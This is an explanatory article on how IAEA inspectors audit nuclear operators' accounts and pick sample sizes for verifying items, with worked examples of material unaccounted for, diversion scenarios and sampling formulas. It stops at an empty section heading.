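# How nuclear inspectors sample and test operators' material accounts

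## What nuclear accountancy records are and how they can be false

Nuclear material accountancy is the measuring, recording and reporting of uranium, plutonium and thorium. Plant operators keep accounts of the material they receive, ship and hold. Their governments send the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check some of the figures against the material itself. The inspectors want to know whether a state has taken material out of civil use, possibly for a weapon, and whether its accounts hide the loss.

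The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires states that join it without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, or safeguards, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The standard terms are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists cite as INFCIRC/153. Safeguards under these terms aim to detect the diversion of significant quantities of material in good time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Accountancy is the main measure, supported by seals and cameras. Each state runs its own accounting system and the IAEA verifies that system's findings, partly through its own measurements, so inspectors start with figures supplied by the state they are checking.

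The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear material accounting with financial accounting and stock control, but adds that the differences are vast. One important difference is that a bank can count money exactly, whereas a plant has to measure powder and liquid, and every measurement is slightly wrong.

### From a drum to a report in Vienna

In this illustrative example, a plant that makes reactor fuel has to record a drum of uranium dioxide powder. The uranium is 4% enriched, meaning that 4% of its weight is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about 0.7% in natural uranium. The recorded figure depends on weighing, sampling and analysis, the three operations listed in the statistics volume of the IAEA's safeguards manual (IAEA, 1982). The operator weighs the drum, subtracts the weight of the empty container and gets 100 kg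 of powder. A technician takes a small sample. The laboratory finds that uranium makes up 87.5% of the sample's weight and confirms the 4% enrichment. The operator therefore records 87.5 kg of uranium, including 3.5 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the weights and laboratory results "source data". The operator keeps them on weighing slips and laboratory sheets, and enters the resulting quantities in a general ledger, the master record of everything that enters or leaves. Each ledger entry covers a batch, which is any portion of material described by a single set of measurements. A batch may be one drum, or twenty drums from the same blend of powder, in which case one sample may supply the uranium concentration for all twenty. An item is a single countable thing, such as a drum or a fuel assembly.

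If the drum has just arrived from another plant, the state must send the IAEA an inventory change report (ICR) within 30 days of the end of the month. The report identifies the batch and gives the date, the origin and destination, and the quantities in grams (87,500 of uranium and 3,500 of uranium-235). A code shows whether the receiving plant measured the drum itself, used the shipper's figure, or repeated a number from an earlier report. One weighing can therefore be the basis for several reports. The IAEA matches each shipment with the corresponding receipt, and twice a year it sends the state a statement of what the accounts add up to. When inspectors audit the books, they trace the figures from the report back to the weighing slip.

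A reported figure can be wrong because of measurement error or a mistake. Measurement error is the difference between the true content of the drum and the measured value. A mistake, as the 1982 manual uses the term, is a difference between the measured value and the reported one. Estimates of measurement error do not cover mistakes, such as a clerk typing 78.5 for 87.5. If an operator enters a wrong number on purpose, the entry looks the same on paper as a mistake.

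### Closing the balance

Operators keep accounts for each material balance area (MBA), which is a plant or part of a plant where the operator can determine everything that crosses the boundary and everything inside it. At intervals, typically once a year, the operator takes stock of the whole area and draws up an itemised list. The state sends the IAEA this physical inventory listing (PIL) and a report of the balance within 30 days. Inspectors arrive during the stocktaking or soon after it. They sort the contents into strata, which are groups of similar items whose declared values come from the same method, such as drums of one powder or trays of pellets.

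The central calculation is a subtraction. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is what the books say should be there, minus what the operator finds:

MUF = (beginning inventory + receipts − shipments) − ending inventory

"Shipments" here covers every recorded decrease, including waste that the operator has measured and thrown away. For the illustrative fuel plant, a year's balance might look like this:

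| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 30,000 |
| Plus receipts | 100,000 |
| Minus shipments and measured waste | 95,000 |
| Book inventory at year's end | 35,000 |
| Minus ending physical inventory | 34,900 |
| **MUF** | **100** |

A hundred kilograms is a lot of material, but some non-zero MUF is expected in a plant that handles loose material. Each line of the table is a sum of many imperfect measurements, and powder settles in pipes and filters where nobody can weigh it properly. MUF can also be negative, which means an apparent gain. A MUF of exactly zero would be unusual, and could mean that the operator calculated one of the entries, such as the waste, by subtracting all the others. This forces the balance to close and makes it worthless as a check.

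The operator does not reopen or remeasure material that exists only as countable items, such as fuel assemblies in a store. Each item keeps the value it came with, and the operator takes stock by counting the items and reading their serial numbers. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should then be zero, and the IAEA treats any other value as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that someone has to investigate.

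In plants with loose material, ordinary measurement error can produce a MUF. Its likely size is usually expressed as a standard deviation, and about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value. The IAEA used operating experience from the 1970s to derive the relative uncertainty that a plant should achieve when it closes a balance. It is 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing (dissolving spent fuel and separating out the plutonium), and 25% for a separate waste store. For the 100,000 kg that came into the illustrative plant, 0.3% is 300 kg. A MUF of 100 kg is a third of that, so ordinary measurement error can explain it.

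### Random error, systematic error and false alarms

Measurement error can be random or systematic. Random error varies from one measurement to the next and tends to cancel out, while systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, so repeating them does not reduce it. If a scale has a random error of 0.1 kg per drum, the total for 300 drums is uncertain by only about 1.7 kg (0.1 times the square root of 300). If the scale instead reads 0.1 kg too high every time, the total is 30 kg too high. Operators can estimate such a bias by weighing objects of known mass and then correct for it, but the correction is itself uncertain and some bias remains. A constant bias matters less when the same scale weighs material coming in and going out, because much of it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other.

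Because of these errors, any test for missing material needs a threshold, and any threshold will sometimes give the wrong result. The false alarm probability, alpha, is the chance that the test signals a loss when nothing is missing. The non-detection probability, beta, is the chance that the test misses a real loss, so the detection probability is one minus beta.

Reducing false alarms at a plutonium plant can make real losses much harder to detect. If the plant processes 800 kg between stocktakings, the IAEA's 1% figure gives a standard deviation of 8 kg. With an alarm set at two standard deviations, about 2% of balances will trigger it when no material is missing, and a real loss of 8 kg will trigger it about 16% of the time. At three standard deviations, the false alarm rate falls to roughly one in 700, but the chance of detecting the 8 kg loss falls to about 2%. The IAEA generally sets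 the false alarm probability, alpha, low, at 1% for example, because inspectors have to follow up every alarm.

Detection probability also means, in inspections that check only a sample of items, the chance that the inspector selects at least one falsified item and recognises it as false. An inspector may select a falsified drum and still miss the problem if the instrument is too crude to show it.

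### How much missing material matters

The 8 kg in the plutonium example is the IAEA's significant quantity (SQ) for that element. An SQ is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It allows for losses in processing, so it is not the same as a critical mass. For highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), the SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235, and for lower enrichments it is 75 kg. An inspection plan also needs a goal amount, M, which is the missing quantity the inspection should be able to detect. M is often one SQ, but the IAEA's manual does not fix its value and treats it as an input from outside the statistics.

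At 4% enrichment, 75 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 1,875 kg of uranium, which fills about 22 drums. An operator could spread the theft of that much uranium across a stratum of 300 drums in different ways, and the IAEA sorts the resulting defects by size. A defect is an item whose true content differs from its record by more than measurement error explains.

- A gross defect is missing all or most of its material. Emptying 22 drums would do.
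- A partial defect is missing some of it. Taking half the powder from each drum would require 43 drums.
- A bias defect is missing only a small fraction. Taking 6.25 kg of uranium, about 7%, from every one of the 300 drums adds up to the same amount.

If a thief empties 22 drums, the inspector's sample may miss them because they are so few, but almost any instrument will expose an empty drum that is sampled. If the thief instead takes 7% from every drum, any drum the inspector picks will contain less than recorded, but detecting the shortfall requires a precise measurement.

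### Two ways to take material

The IAEA distinguishes two basic methods of concealment at plants with loose material, according to whether the books stay true.

In "diversion into MUF" the operator removes material and records the lower stock that remains. If 22 drums' worth, 1,925 kg, left the illustrative plant this way, the ending inventory in the table would fall from 34,900 kg to 32,975 kg, and MUF would rise from 100 kg to 2,025 kg. Every entry would be accurate. The diverter hopes that inspectors will attribute the MUF to measurement uncertainty. That is unlikely to work at this plant, because 2,025 kg is nearly seven standard deviations, but it is much more likely to work at the plutonium plant, where one SQ equals one standard deviation. Poor measurements, large inventories and high throughput all make this kind of diversion harder to detect, and an operator has some influence over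 at least the quality of the measurements.

"Diversion into D" (the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's) leaves the books false. The operator empties the same 22 drums but still lists each at 87.5 kg. The recorded ending inventory stays at 34,900 kg and MUF stays at 100 kg, so no test of MUF alone will detect the diversion, however good the measurements are. The operator does not have to alter any entries, because the old figures become false once the powder is gone. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring the drums and comparing the results with the records. An operator can also actively falsify entries by overstating shipments or understating receipts. Entries for waste deserve particular suspicion because an invented discard lowers the book inventory and can bring MUF to whatever value the operator wants, unless inspectors verify that the waste was real.

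A careful diverter may well combine the methods. In one example in the IAEA's manual, 100 units go missing, of which 40 appear as MUF and 60 are hidden by false data. Neither MUF nor the inspector's comparison of drums shows the full loss, so inspectors also use a statistic called MUF-D, which adds the two parts together. These checks apply only to material that the operator presents for inspection, so a plant's balance will not reveal the loss if a state removes material before inspectors could have seen it.

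### What a routine inspection may verify

INFCIRC/153 gives routine inspections three purposes. Inspectors may verify that the state's reports are consistent with the operator's records. They may verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of all nuclear material under safeguards. They may also verify information on the possible causes of MUF, differences between shippers' and receivers' figures, and uncertainties in the book inventory. To do so, they may examine records, make independent measurements and check the calibration of the operator's instruments.

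Each purpose of inspection addresses a different kind of falsehood. Comparing reports with records will expose a state that changes its operator's numbers before reporting them to the IAEA, but it can't detect 22 empty drums whose entries agree in every document. To detect those, inspectors need the right to verify quantity and composition. When diversion is hidden in material unaccounted for (MUF), the books contain nothing to contradict, so inspectors need the right to ask what caused the MUF.

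The IAEA has the right to verify all the material but not the means to measure all of it. Its text requires routine inspections to be kept to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and lists random sampling as one way to keep them to that minimum. The text also limits inspection time by a formula, which allows at most about 160 inspector-days a year for a plant like the illustrative one. Those days have to cover receipts and shipments as well as the stocktaking. During routine inspections, inspectors have access only to agreed points in the plant and to the records. If the resulting information is inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection with wider access after consulting the state.

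Inspectors plan this limited effort as though someone were trying to defeat it. The IAEA's manual bases the amount of inspection on the best strategy open to a diverter, who will choose which items to falsify, and by how much, to have the best chance of escaping detection. Most wrong entries are presumably innocent, such as copying slips, misread labels or calculations that use the wrong container weight. The IAEA expects some discrepancies to have such causes, and follow-up is partly meant to find them. Planning for honest slips would lead to a different inspection. A sample designed to find 22 empty drums among 300 will usually miss a single mistyped weight. This is tolerable for safeguards because one drum holds less than a twentieth of a significant quantity.

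## Checking the books against source documents and state reports

Inspectors audit the operator's records before comparing measurements with them, because the comparison needs correct figures. The IAEA calls this audit the examination of records. Inspectors review the plant's accounts, check them against its operating records, update the book inventory, and compare the plant's books with the state's reports. They can find copying mistakes, wrong arithmetic, missing entries, and reports that differ from the operator's figures.

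### From the weighing slip to the state's report

When the illustrative fuel plant ships a batch of 20 drums, the first documents are the weighing slips, laboratory results and shipping papers. Staff copy the details onto an inventory change document, which has its own identity number and lists the date, the type of change, the batch, the number of drums, the sending and receiving areas, and the source of the weight. At a plant with many transactions, the figures then go into a journal, a list in date order, and from there into the general ledger. A plant with computerised accounts may skip the journal. The IAEA's accounting handbook requires every ledger entry to have a reference number that leads back to the original document. National rules contain similar requirements. For example, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires records that identify each batch and give its measurement data,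 the date of every inventory change and, where appropriate, the shipper and recipient.

The ledger's running total is the book inventory. The list of inventory items separately records what the operator found when taking stock, drum by drum. The handbook advises staff to put a coloured label on each drum after counting it, so that nobody counts it twice, and to have different people write and check the list.

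The state's reports to the IAEA should agree with these records. The inventory change report (ICR) should match the changes in the ledger, and the physical inventory listing (PIL) should match the item list. The material balance report (MBR) shows how material unaccounted for (MUF) was calculated, with one total for each type of change. Its figures should follow from the other two reports.

Plants also keep operating records, which include instrument calibrations, the steps staff took during the stocktaking and, at reactors, power output. Inspectors compare these records with the accounts. A reactor's power output determines roughly how much uranium it consumed and how much plutonium it made, so an operator who understates plutonium in the ledger also has to falsify the power records.

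### What inspectors check in full and what they sample

The IAEA's 1982 statistical manual divides the work as follows.

| Check | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Adding up each stratum, and combining the subtotals to calculate MUF | Normally everything |
| Comparing the plant's records with the state's reports | Everything, after the inspection |
| Recalculating the content of individual items from source data | Usually a random sample |
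| Counting items | Everything or a random sample |

There are few subtotals, and a mistake in any of them directly affects MUF, so it makes sense to check them all. Comparing records with reports is also simple, because the numbers should be the same. States may round the figures in their reports, but the MBR has a separate line for rounding adjustments, so rounding should not explain any other difference.

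Inspectors also calculate the book inventory themselves, starting from the value they established at the previous inspection and applying every change recorded since. If the operator has altered an older entry without disclosing it, the ledger's total will not match the inspectors' total.

Recalculating individual items takes longer. The inspector picks drums at random from the operator's list, finds them, and repeats the calculation for each one from the slips and laboratory sheets. This reveals arithmetic errors and laboratory results copied from the wrong batch. The inspector can also give the same drums a quick physical test, such as tipping them to feel whether they are roughly the right weight, and so use one random sample to check both the paperwork and the material.

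The IAEA's handbook advises national inspectors to follow entries in both directions, from the record to its source and from the source to the record. Starting from the ledger, an inspector can find an entry that has no weighing slip behind it, such as an invented discard. This check alone would miss a delivery that never reached the ledger, which the inspector can find by starting from the slips.

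The audit also supports the statistics that come later, because the manual's formulas for measurement error assume that the data contain no recording mistakes.

### What one line of a report contains

Each state has detailed arrangements with the IAEA, and the part called Code 10 fixes the format of the accounting reports. A model version from 2001, the IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use*, describes every field. If a single drum arrived at the illustrative plant from elsewhere in the same country, the main entries in the ICR might be:

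| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | RD | Domestic receipt |
| Batch name | A417 | Same name as the shipper used |
| Number of items | 1 | One drum |
| Material description | GQMB | Ceramic-grade powder; dioxide; drum of 50–100 litres; unirradiated, pure and stable |
| Element | E | Enriched uranium |
| Weight of element | 87,500 g | Total uranium |
| Weight of fissile isotope | 3,500 g | Uranium-235 |
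| Measurement basis | N | Measured elsewhere |

The line also gives the date, the two material balance areas (MBAs) and the point in the plant where the drum came in. States number the reports for each MBA consecutively and number every line within them. A gap in the sequence therefore means a report is missing, and anyone correcting an entry can identify it by its report and line numbers.

The measurement basis has four possible codes:

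- M, "measured": the MBA making the report measured the material.
- N, "measured elsewhere": the figure comes from a measurement at another MBA.
- T, "tagged": the MBA measured the material earlier, has already reported the result and has not repeated the measurement.
- L, "labelled": the figure comes from another MBA, and the present one has already reported it without remeasuring the material.

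The drum in the example arrives with code N. If the plant has still not measured it by the next stocktaking, its code in the inventory listing will be L. If the plant measures it on arrival and then leaves it in the store, the code will be T.

A figure with code T or L is weaker evidence of what is in the drum today, because it stays the same if someone takes powder out after the weighing. An auditor who compares the new listing with the earlier report will find that they agree, but only because one is a copy of the other. The balance does not reveal the loss either, because a drum listed at 87.5 kg in both the opening and closing inventories cancels out of the MUF calculation, even if it is now empty.

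According to the handbook, operators may be reluctant to remeasure every item because of the cost of analysis. The handbook allows plants to set rules for accepting earlier values, for example when the state authority or the IAEA has measured and sealed an item. An intact seal makes the earlier value much more credible because it is evidence that nobody has opened the container since.

A plant uses code M even when it has measured only some of the quantities in the line. For example, it may measure the total uranium but accept the shipper's figure for enrichment. It still reports the batch as measured, although the 3,500 g of uranium-235 depends partly on a measurement the plant didn't make.

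### Matching shipments with receipts

A shipment appears in the accounts of two material balance areas (MBAs), so the IAEA can compare the two records without visiting either plant. It does this through transit matching, which pairs each reported shipment with a receipt and each receipt with a shipment, within and between states. Twice a year it sends states the results and asks for any information it needs to follow up. Code 10 makes the pairing easier by requiring the shipper and receiver to use the same batch name and material description.

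The receiver also has to report the shipper's weight at first, even if its own scales give a different one, so the two reports should contain exactly the same quantity. If they differ, either someone has made a reporting mistake or the material that arrived is not what was shipped, since measurement error would not explain the difference.

The receiver records any difference between its measurement and the shipper's in a separate entry. In the IAEA's example, the shipper's figure for a drum is 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg. The shipper/receiver difference is 100 − 95 = 5 kg, and a positive value means an apparent loss. The receiver first books 100 kg, then reports the 5 kg difference on the day it establishes the discrepancy, which lowers its book inventory to 95 kg. If the next stocktaking also finds 95 kg, material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. Without the adjustment, the 5 kg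 would have appeared in the receiver's MUF and looked like a loss inside the plant.

The adjustment also lets a dishonest receiver hide the removal of material. It could receive 100 kg, remove 5 kg, and report that only 95 kg had arrived. MUF would still be zero. The 1982 manual says that complete protection requires additional statistics, such as shipper/receiver differences, alongside the main tests of the balance. It is useful to add up these differences over several balance periods, because a small loss on every delivery will make the sum grow steadily. A biased scale can have the same effect, so a steady trend is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove theft.

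Shipper/receiver differences arise at plants that handle powder or liquid, but not normally at power reactors, because reactor operators mostly use the shipper's values for fuel. The IAEA's handbook suggests dividing such a plant into three material balance areas, one for incoming material, one for the process and one for finished products. Disagreements with suppliers then stay in the first area's accounts, and the process area has a smaller inventory, so its material unaccounted for is a more sensitive indicator. The handbook also tells national authorities to set limits for shipper/receiver differences and to investigate significant ones. Extreme cases require a special report to the IAEA.

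### A shipment entered wrongly

Suppose the illustrative plant ships its 20 drums, which hold 1,750 kg of uranium, and a clerk types 1,570 kg into the ledger. The shipping paper has the correct figure, but the state prepares its ICR from the ledger, so the IAEA receives the wrong number.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Ledger total against ledger entries | The sum is correct, so nothing shows |
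| Ledger against the state's ICR | Both contain 1,570 kg, so nothing shows |
| Book inventory against stocktaking | MUF rises from 100 kg to 280 kg |
| Ledger against weighing slips | 1,570 kg against 1,750 kg, if the inspector checks this entry |
| Shipper's ICR against receiver's ICR | 1,570 kg against 1,750 kg |

Neither of the two checks that inspectors carry out in full detects the mistake. Understating a shipment by 180 kg leaves the book inventory 180 kg too high, which changes MUF. But the standard deviation for this plant's balance is about 300 kg, so a MUF of 280 kg would not look unusual. Transit matching reliably exposes the error, because the receiver copied its figure from the shipping paper, not the shipper's ledger.

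This depends on the shipping paper being right. If the operator had printed it from the faulty ledger entry, both reports would show 1,570 kg and match. The receiver's own measurement of about 1,750 kg would then reveal the mistake, giving a shipper/receiver difference of roughly −180 kg, an apparent gain of more than a tenth. If the receiver did not measure the drums, the mistake could go unnoticed until someone compared the ledger with the original slips.

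### Books that agree and are false

The 1982 manual gives an example of false accounts that balance exactly. The example ignores measurement error for simplicity. A plant begins the year with 1,000 units of material, but the operator records only 900 and removes the other 100 during the year.

| Entry | Books | Actual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 900 | 1,000 |
| Plus receipts | 500 | 500 |
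| Minus shipments and waste | 800 | 800 |
| Minus ending inventory | 600 | 600 |
| **MUF** | **0** | **100** |

Suppose the operator has destroyed the slips for the missing 100 units, or never made any. Every remaining slip matches the ledger, the ledger matches the state's reports, and all the totals add up. Inspectors who arrive at the end of the year could measure every item on the closing list and find nothing wrong, because the closing list is accurate. To discover the falsehood, they would have had to examine the beginning inventory while the extra material was still there.

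Code 10 makes this harder by requiring the opening inventory in each MBR to equal the closing inventory in the one before it. To start the year at a false 900 units, the operator must also have falsely reported 900 at the end of the previous year, which would have added 100 units to that year's MUF unless another false entry cancelled it. The rule offers no protection for a state's first report on its material, which has no earlier balance to match.

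The reliability of transit matching depends on how independent the shipper and receiver are. A government that controls both could have them report the same false weight, and the reports would match. To do this with an international shipment, it would need help from someone in another country.

The IAEA's handbook compares the system to a bank's accounts, which will reveal any loss of money, regardless of who took it or how, provided nobody has tampered with the accounts. External auditors who suspect a bank's management cannot assume this. Nuclear inspectors are in much the same position, so they have to measure some of the material.

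### Late reports, errors and corrections

Most problems the IAEA finds in these reports are presumably more mundane than fraud. In 2016, four of its staff, Kaulich, Gyane, Norman and Rialhe, wrote in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management* that the IAEA was receiving some 960,000 declarations and report entries a year and expected the number to keep rising. A dedicated section checked their format, correctness and consistency with one another. Kaulich and colleagues wrote that the timeliness, accuracy and completeness of states' declarations could still be improved, but they gave no rate for late or inconsistent reports.

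The causes they listed were mostly administrative. Some national authorities depended on one person, or had experienced staff retiring without trained successors. Others had too few staff or unclear legal powers. At several recent training events, most operators of small sites outside the main nuclear facilities had not known they had to report to their national authority, and thought their existing licences were enough. In the few states with no safeguards law, reports came late or not at all.

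Small holdings matter for transit matching, because a shipment cannot be matched if one side fails to report it. John Kinney, also of the IAEA, wrote in the same issue of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's journal that forty states with special arrangements for small quantities had submitted initial reports. Together they had declared only 1.24 significant quantities of material, almost all of it natural or depleted uranium. Late reports from such states leave gaps in the matching of world trade but involve little material.

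Electronic reporting removes some routine errors, such as those made when someone retypes a paper form. By 2016 most reports reached the IAEA by encrypted email or on digital media, and only rarely on paper. The IAEA gave national authorities software to prepare the reports and convert them into text files it could process automatically. Several countries had moved from paper to electronic reports with its help, although some found the change difficult. Such software can check that a report is complete and in the right format, but those checks don't catch transposed digits, such as 1,570 kg entered instead of 1,750 kg.

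When a state finds a mistake, it corrects it in a later report of the same type. For the 20 drums, it would add a line to a new ICR, enter the number of the original report and line in the "correction to" field, and repeat the whole entry with 1,750 kg in place of 1,570 kg. If the state had already sent the IAEA its balance for that period, it would also have to correct the shipment total and MUF in another MBR. States use the same procedure when a better measurement replaces an earlier one, so a correction does not necessarily mean that the state made a mistake. In exceptional cases, a state can ask the IAEA in writing to change certain data on its behalf. The IAEA keeps a record of every change to the accounting data, so a state cannot use a correction to erase what it first reported.

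## How many items to check

After auditing the books, inspectors check a sample of the items themselves. In the simplest kind of check, called attribute sampling, they classify each item they pick as defective or not. The number of items they need to check depends on how many defects a thief would have had to create and how large a chance of missing all of them the inspectors will accept. The basic calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every defective item they pick.

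### The chance of drawing no defect

Suppose a thief has emptied 22 of the 300 drums at the illustrative fuel plant. The first drum an inspector draws has a 278 in 300 chance of being full. If it is full, 277 of the remaining 299 are too, so the chance that the first two are both full is 278/300 × 277/299. The chance that the first ten are all full is about 46%.

This is the hypergeometric model, which applies when each draw removes an item from the pool. For a stratum of N items with D defects, and a sample of n, the chance of drawing no defect is

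C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

This formula is awkward to solve for n, but there is a simple approximation. Imagine that the inspectors have already chosen their n drums and the thief then picks drums to empty without knowing the choice. The first emptied drum falls outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the second falls outside with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), which is slightly lower, and so on for all D drums. The product of these factors can't be larger than (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that expression equal to beta, the accepted chance of missing everything, gives

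n = N × (1 − beta^(1/D))

The IAEA's glossary lists this as its basic sample size formula. D is the goal amount M divided by the average content of an item. Inspectors round both D and n up to whole numbers. For the 300 drums and a 95% chance of detection, the formula gives a sample of 39.

An exact calculation gives 37. The approximation slightly overstates the chance of missing the defects, so it tends to call for more checks than necessary. Krieger and Burr show in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact method saves at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards. They recommend it where each sample is expensive. Inspectors never need to draw more than N − D + 1 items, because a sample of that size is larger than the number of sound items and must include a defect.

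### One defect is enough

The IAEA counts a single defect as detection, so the calculation uses the chance that the sample contains none. Burr (2016) calls this zero-defect sampling and describes it as the agency's historical practice. The IAEA uses this rule in its 1982 manual because it keeps the sample small. If inspectors reacted only after finding a second defective drum, they would have to check 58 of the 300 drums, instead of 37, to keep the 95% chance of detection.

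The rule also means the test has no false alarms in the usual sense, since inspectors can't find a defect in a stratum that has none. A defect may still be an innocent mistake, so "detection" in these formulas means only that inspectors have found something they need to explain.

### Two examples from the manual

The IAEA manual works through two cases with beta set at 0.05. One is the incoming material at a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel. There are 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium. The goal amount is 1,500 kg, so a thief would have to empty 75 items. The formula gives 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) = 469.87, so the inspectors check 470.

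The other case is a store of mixed oxide powder, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides, with 360 items containing 0.375 kg of plutonium each. The goal amount is 8 kg, one significant quantity. Dividing 8 by 0.375 gives 21.33, which the manual uses in the formula without rounding. The result is 47.16, or 48 checks. Under the current rule, D is 22, because 21 items contain only 7.875 kg and a thief would need one more to reach the goal amount. The formula then gives 45.83, or 46 checks.

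The percentage of items to check depends only on beta and D. It is about 13% for both the plutonium store and the 300 drums at the fuel plant, because D is 22 in each case. It is only 4% for the 12,000 uranium items, because a thief would have to empty 75 of them.

As a rule of thumb for large strata, inspectors need roughly three checks for every goal amount of material in the stratum to have a 95% chance of detection. The 12,000 items hold 240,000 kg, or 160 goal amounts, which suggests about 480 checks. A separate calculation in the manual, which treats inspection as a game between inspector and diverter, gives 479.

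### Verification levels

The manual's examples use a 95% chance of detection, but inspectors can choose a different target. The IAEA's current glossary calls this target a verification level and lists three common ones: high (0.9), medium (0.5) and low (0.2). For the plutonium store, these levels require very different amounts of work.

| Target detection probability | Beta | Items to check out of 360 |
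|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (low) | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.9 (high) | 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.95 (1982 example) | 0.05 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 68 |

The first checks add the most to the chance of catching a thief. Twelve checks give an even chance, but raising the chance from 95% to 99% takes an extra 22. A low verification level is still useful, because a thief who takes a significant quantity runs a one-in-five risk of being caught by just four checks.

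These levels are targets, and the glossary warns that inspectors may achieve less if their instruments fail to show some defects.

### Why a few large defects are harder to find

If inspectors recognise every defect in the items they check, a thief is less likely to be caught by emptying a few items than by taking a little from many. The table shows this effect for a loss of 8 kg from the plutonium store.

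| Share taken from each falsified item | Items falsified | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 46 |
| Half | 43 | 25 |
| One-tenth | 214 | 6 |

The last figure shows the formula's caution. With more than half the store falsified, four checks would really be enough.

The manual therefore bases the sample size on a thief who empties each chosen item completely. A sample large enough to detect a theft that leaves 22 items empty will also detect one that leaves 43 half-empty, provided that the test can distinguish a half-empty item from a full one. The calculation also assumes that the thief takes the same amount from every falsified item, an assumption specialists call the equal diversion hypothesis.

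Sampling saves much less work when each item holds a lot of material. In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) consider a reactor pond that holds 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. Emptying four would yield 8 kg. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, inspectors would have to check 1,094 assemblies, or 44% of the pond.

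Their other example is a pond of 500 larger assemblies, each containing 9 kg of plutonium. Each assembly holds more than a significant quantity, so D is 1 and the formula reduces to n = N × (1 − beta). For 90% detection, inspectors have to check 90% of the assemblies, or 450, so sampling has almost no advantage over checking everything. This is consistent with *Statistical Sampling Plans for Prior Measurement Verification*, a study for the US nuclear regulator in which Piepel and Brouns (1982) concluded that sampling compares well with a complete check when many containers are defective and the test for defects is good.

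### Items that hold different amounts

The formula uses the average content of an item, as if every drum in the stratum held the same amount. Jaech and Donoho, writing at the IAEA, noted in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (1989) that this assumption is generally wrong to some extent. The error matters because a thief who takes the fullest drums needs fewer of them than the average suggests.

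If half of the 360 plutonium items hold 0.5 kg and the other half 0.25 kg, the average is still 0.375 kg, so the formula still gives 22 defects and 46 checks. But a thief could get 8 kg by emptying only 16 of the 0.5 kg items. The chance that 46 checks miss all 16 is about 11%, more than twice the intended 5%.

*Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) studies a more general version of this problem. In its model, each item's content varies randomly around the average, and the operator empties as few items as possible to collect a significant quantity. The number of emptied items and the sample size inspectors need both vary as a result, so the paper evaluates the expected sample size as a measure of cost and the expected chance of selecting a falsified item as a measure of effectiveness.

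One simple remedy is to plan for 16 defects among all 360 items, which takes 62 checks. Sampling the two kinds of item separately takes fewer checks, with 31 for the 180 fuller items and 17 for the other 180. The total of 48 is only two more than in the original plan. Piepel and Brouns recommend this kind of grouping whenever containers fall into relatively uniform groups. If the contents vary too much for that, inspectors can give each container a chance of selection proportional to the amount it holds.

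### Why separate samples still protect the total

Inspectors divide the material into strata and make the sample in each one large enough to detect the loss of the whole goal amount from that stratum. The IAEA manual shows that it doesn't help a thief to take a little from each stratum instead, even though the risk of detection in each one is lower.

If the thief takes only a fraction f of the goal amount from one stratum, the number of defects there is multiplied by f, and the chance of missing them all rises from beta to beta^f. With beta at 0.05 and 40% of the goal amount taken, that chance is 0.05^0.4, or about 0.30. To escape detection, the thief has to get past the sample in every stratum, so the chances multiply. Multiplying powers of beta adds their exponents, and the fractions taken from all the strata add up to 1, so the overall chance of escape is still beta, however the thief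 divides the loss.

The manual illustrates this with seven strata at the low-enriched uranium plant. The samples total 994 of 67,730 items, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. The last three columns show different ways of taking that amount.

| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Checks | Split 1 (kg) | Split 2 (kg) | Split 3 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 | 400 | 760 |
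| 2 | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.4332 | 3 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| 5 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| **Overall non-detection** | | | | **0.0443** | **0.0494** | **0.0430** |

In split 2, the thief empties 20 items in stratum 1, 200 in stratum 2 and 25 in stratum 6. The inspectors miss the loss with probability 0.45 in stratum 1, 0.14 in stratum 2 and 0.81 in stratum 6. None of the three samples is reliable alone, but the probability that the inspectors miss all three losses is 0.0494.

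The results are slightly below 0.05 because the inspectors round every sample size up. The manual's calculation also appears to use 4 kg per item in strata 5 and 7 by mistake, instead of the 5 kg listed. Correcting this raises the figures for splits 1 and 3 to about 0.047 and 0.049, still under the limit.

The table also shows how the formula divides the checks among the strata. Stratum 2 has four times as many items as stratum 1 but needs almost the same number of checks, because both hold about 240,000 kg of uranium. Stratum 3 has 2,770 items but needs only three checks. Its items are so small that a thief who emptied all of them would still have less than 1,500 kg.

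### The cost of one weak stratum

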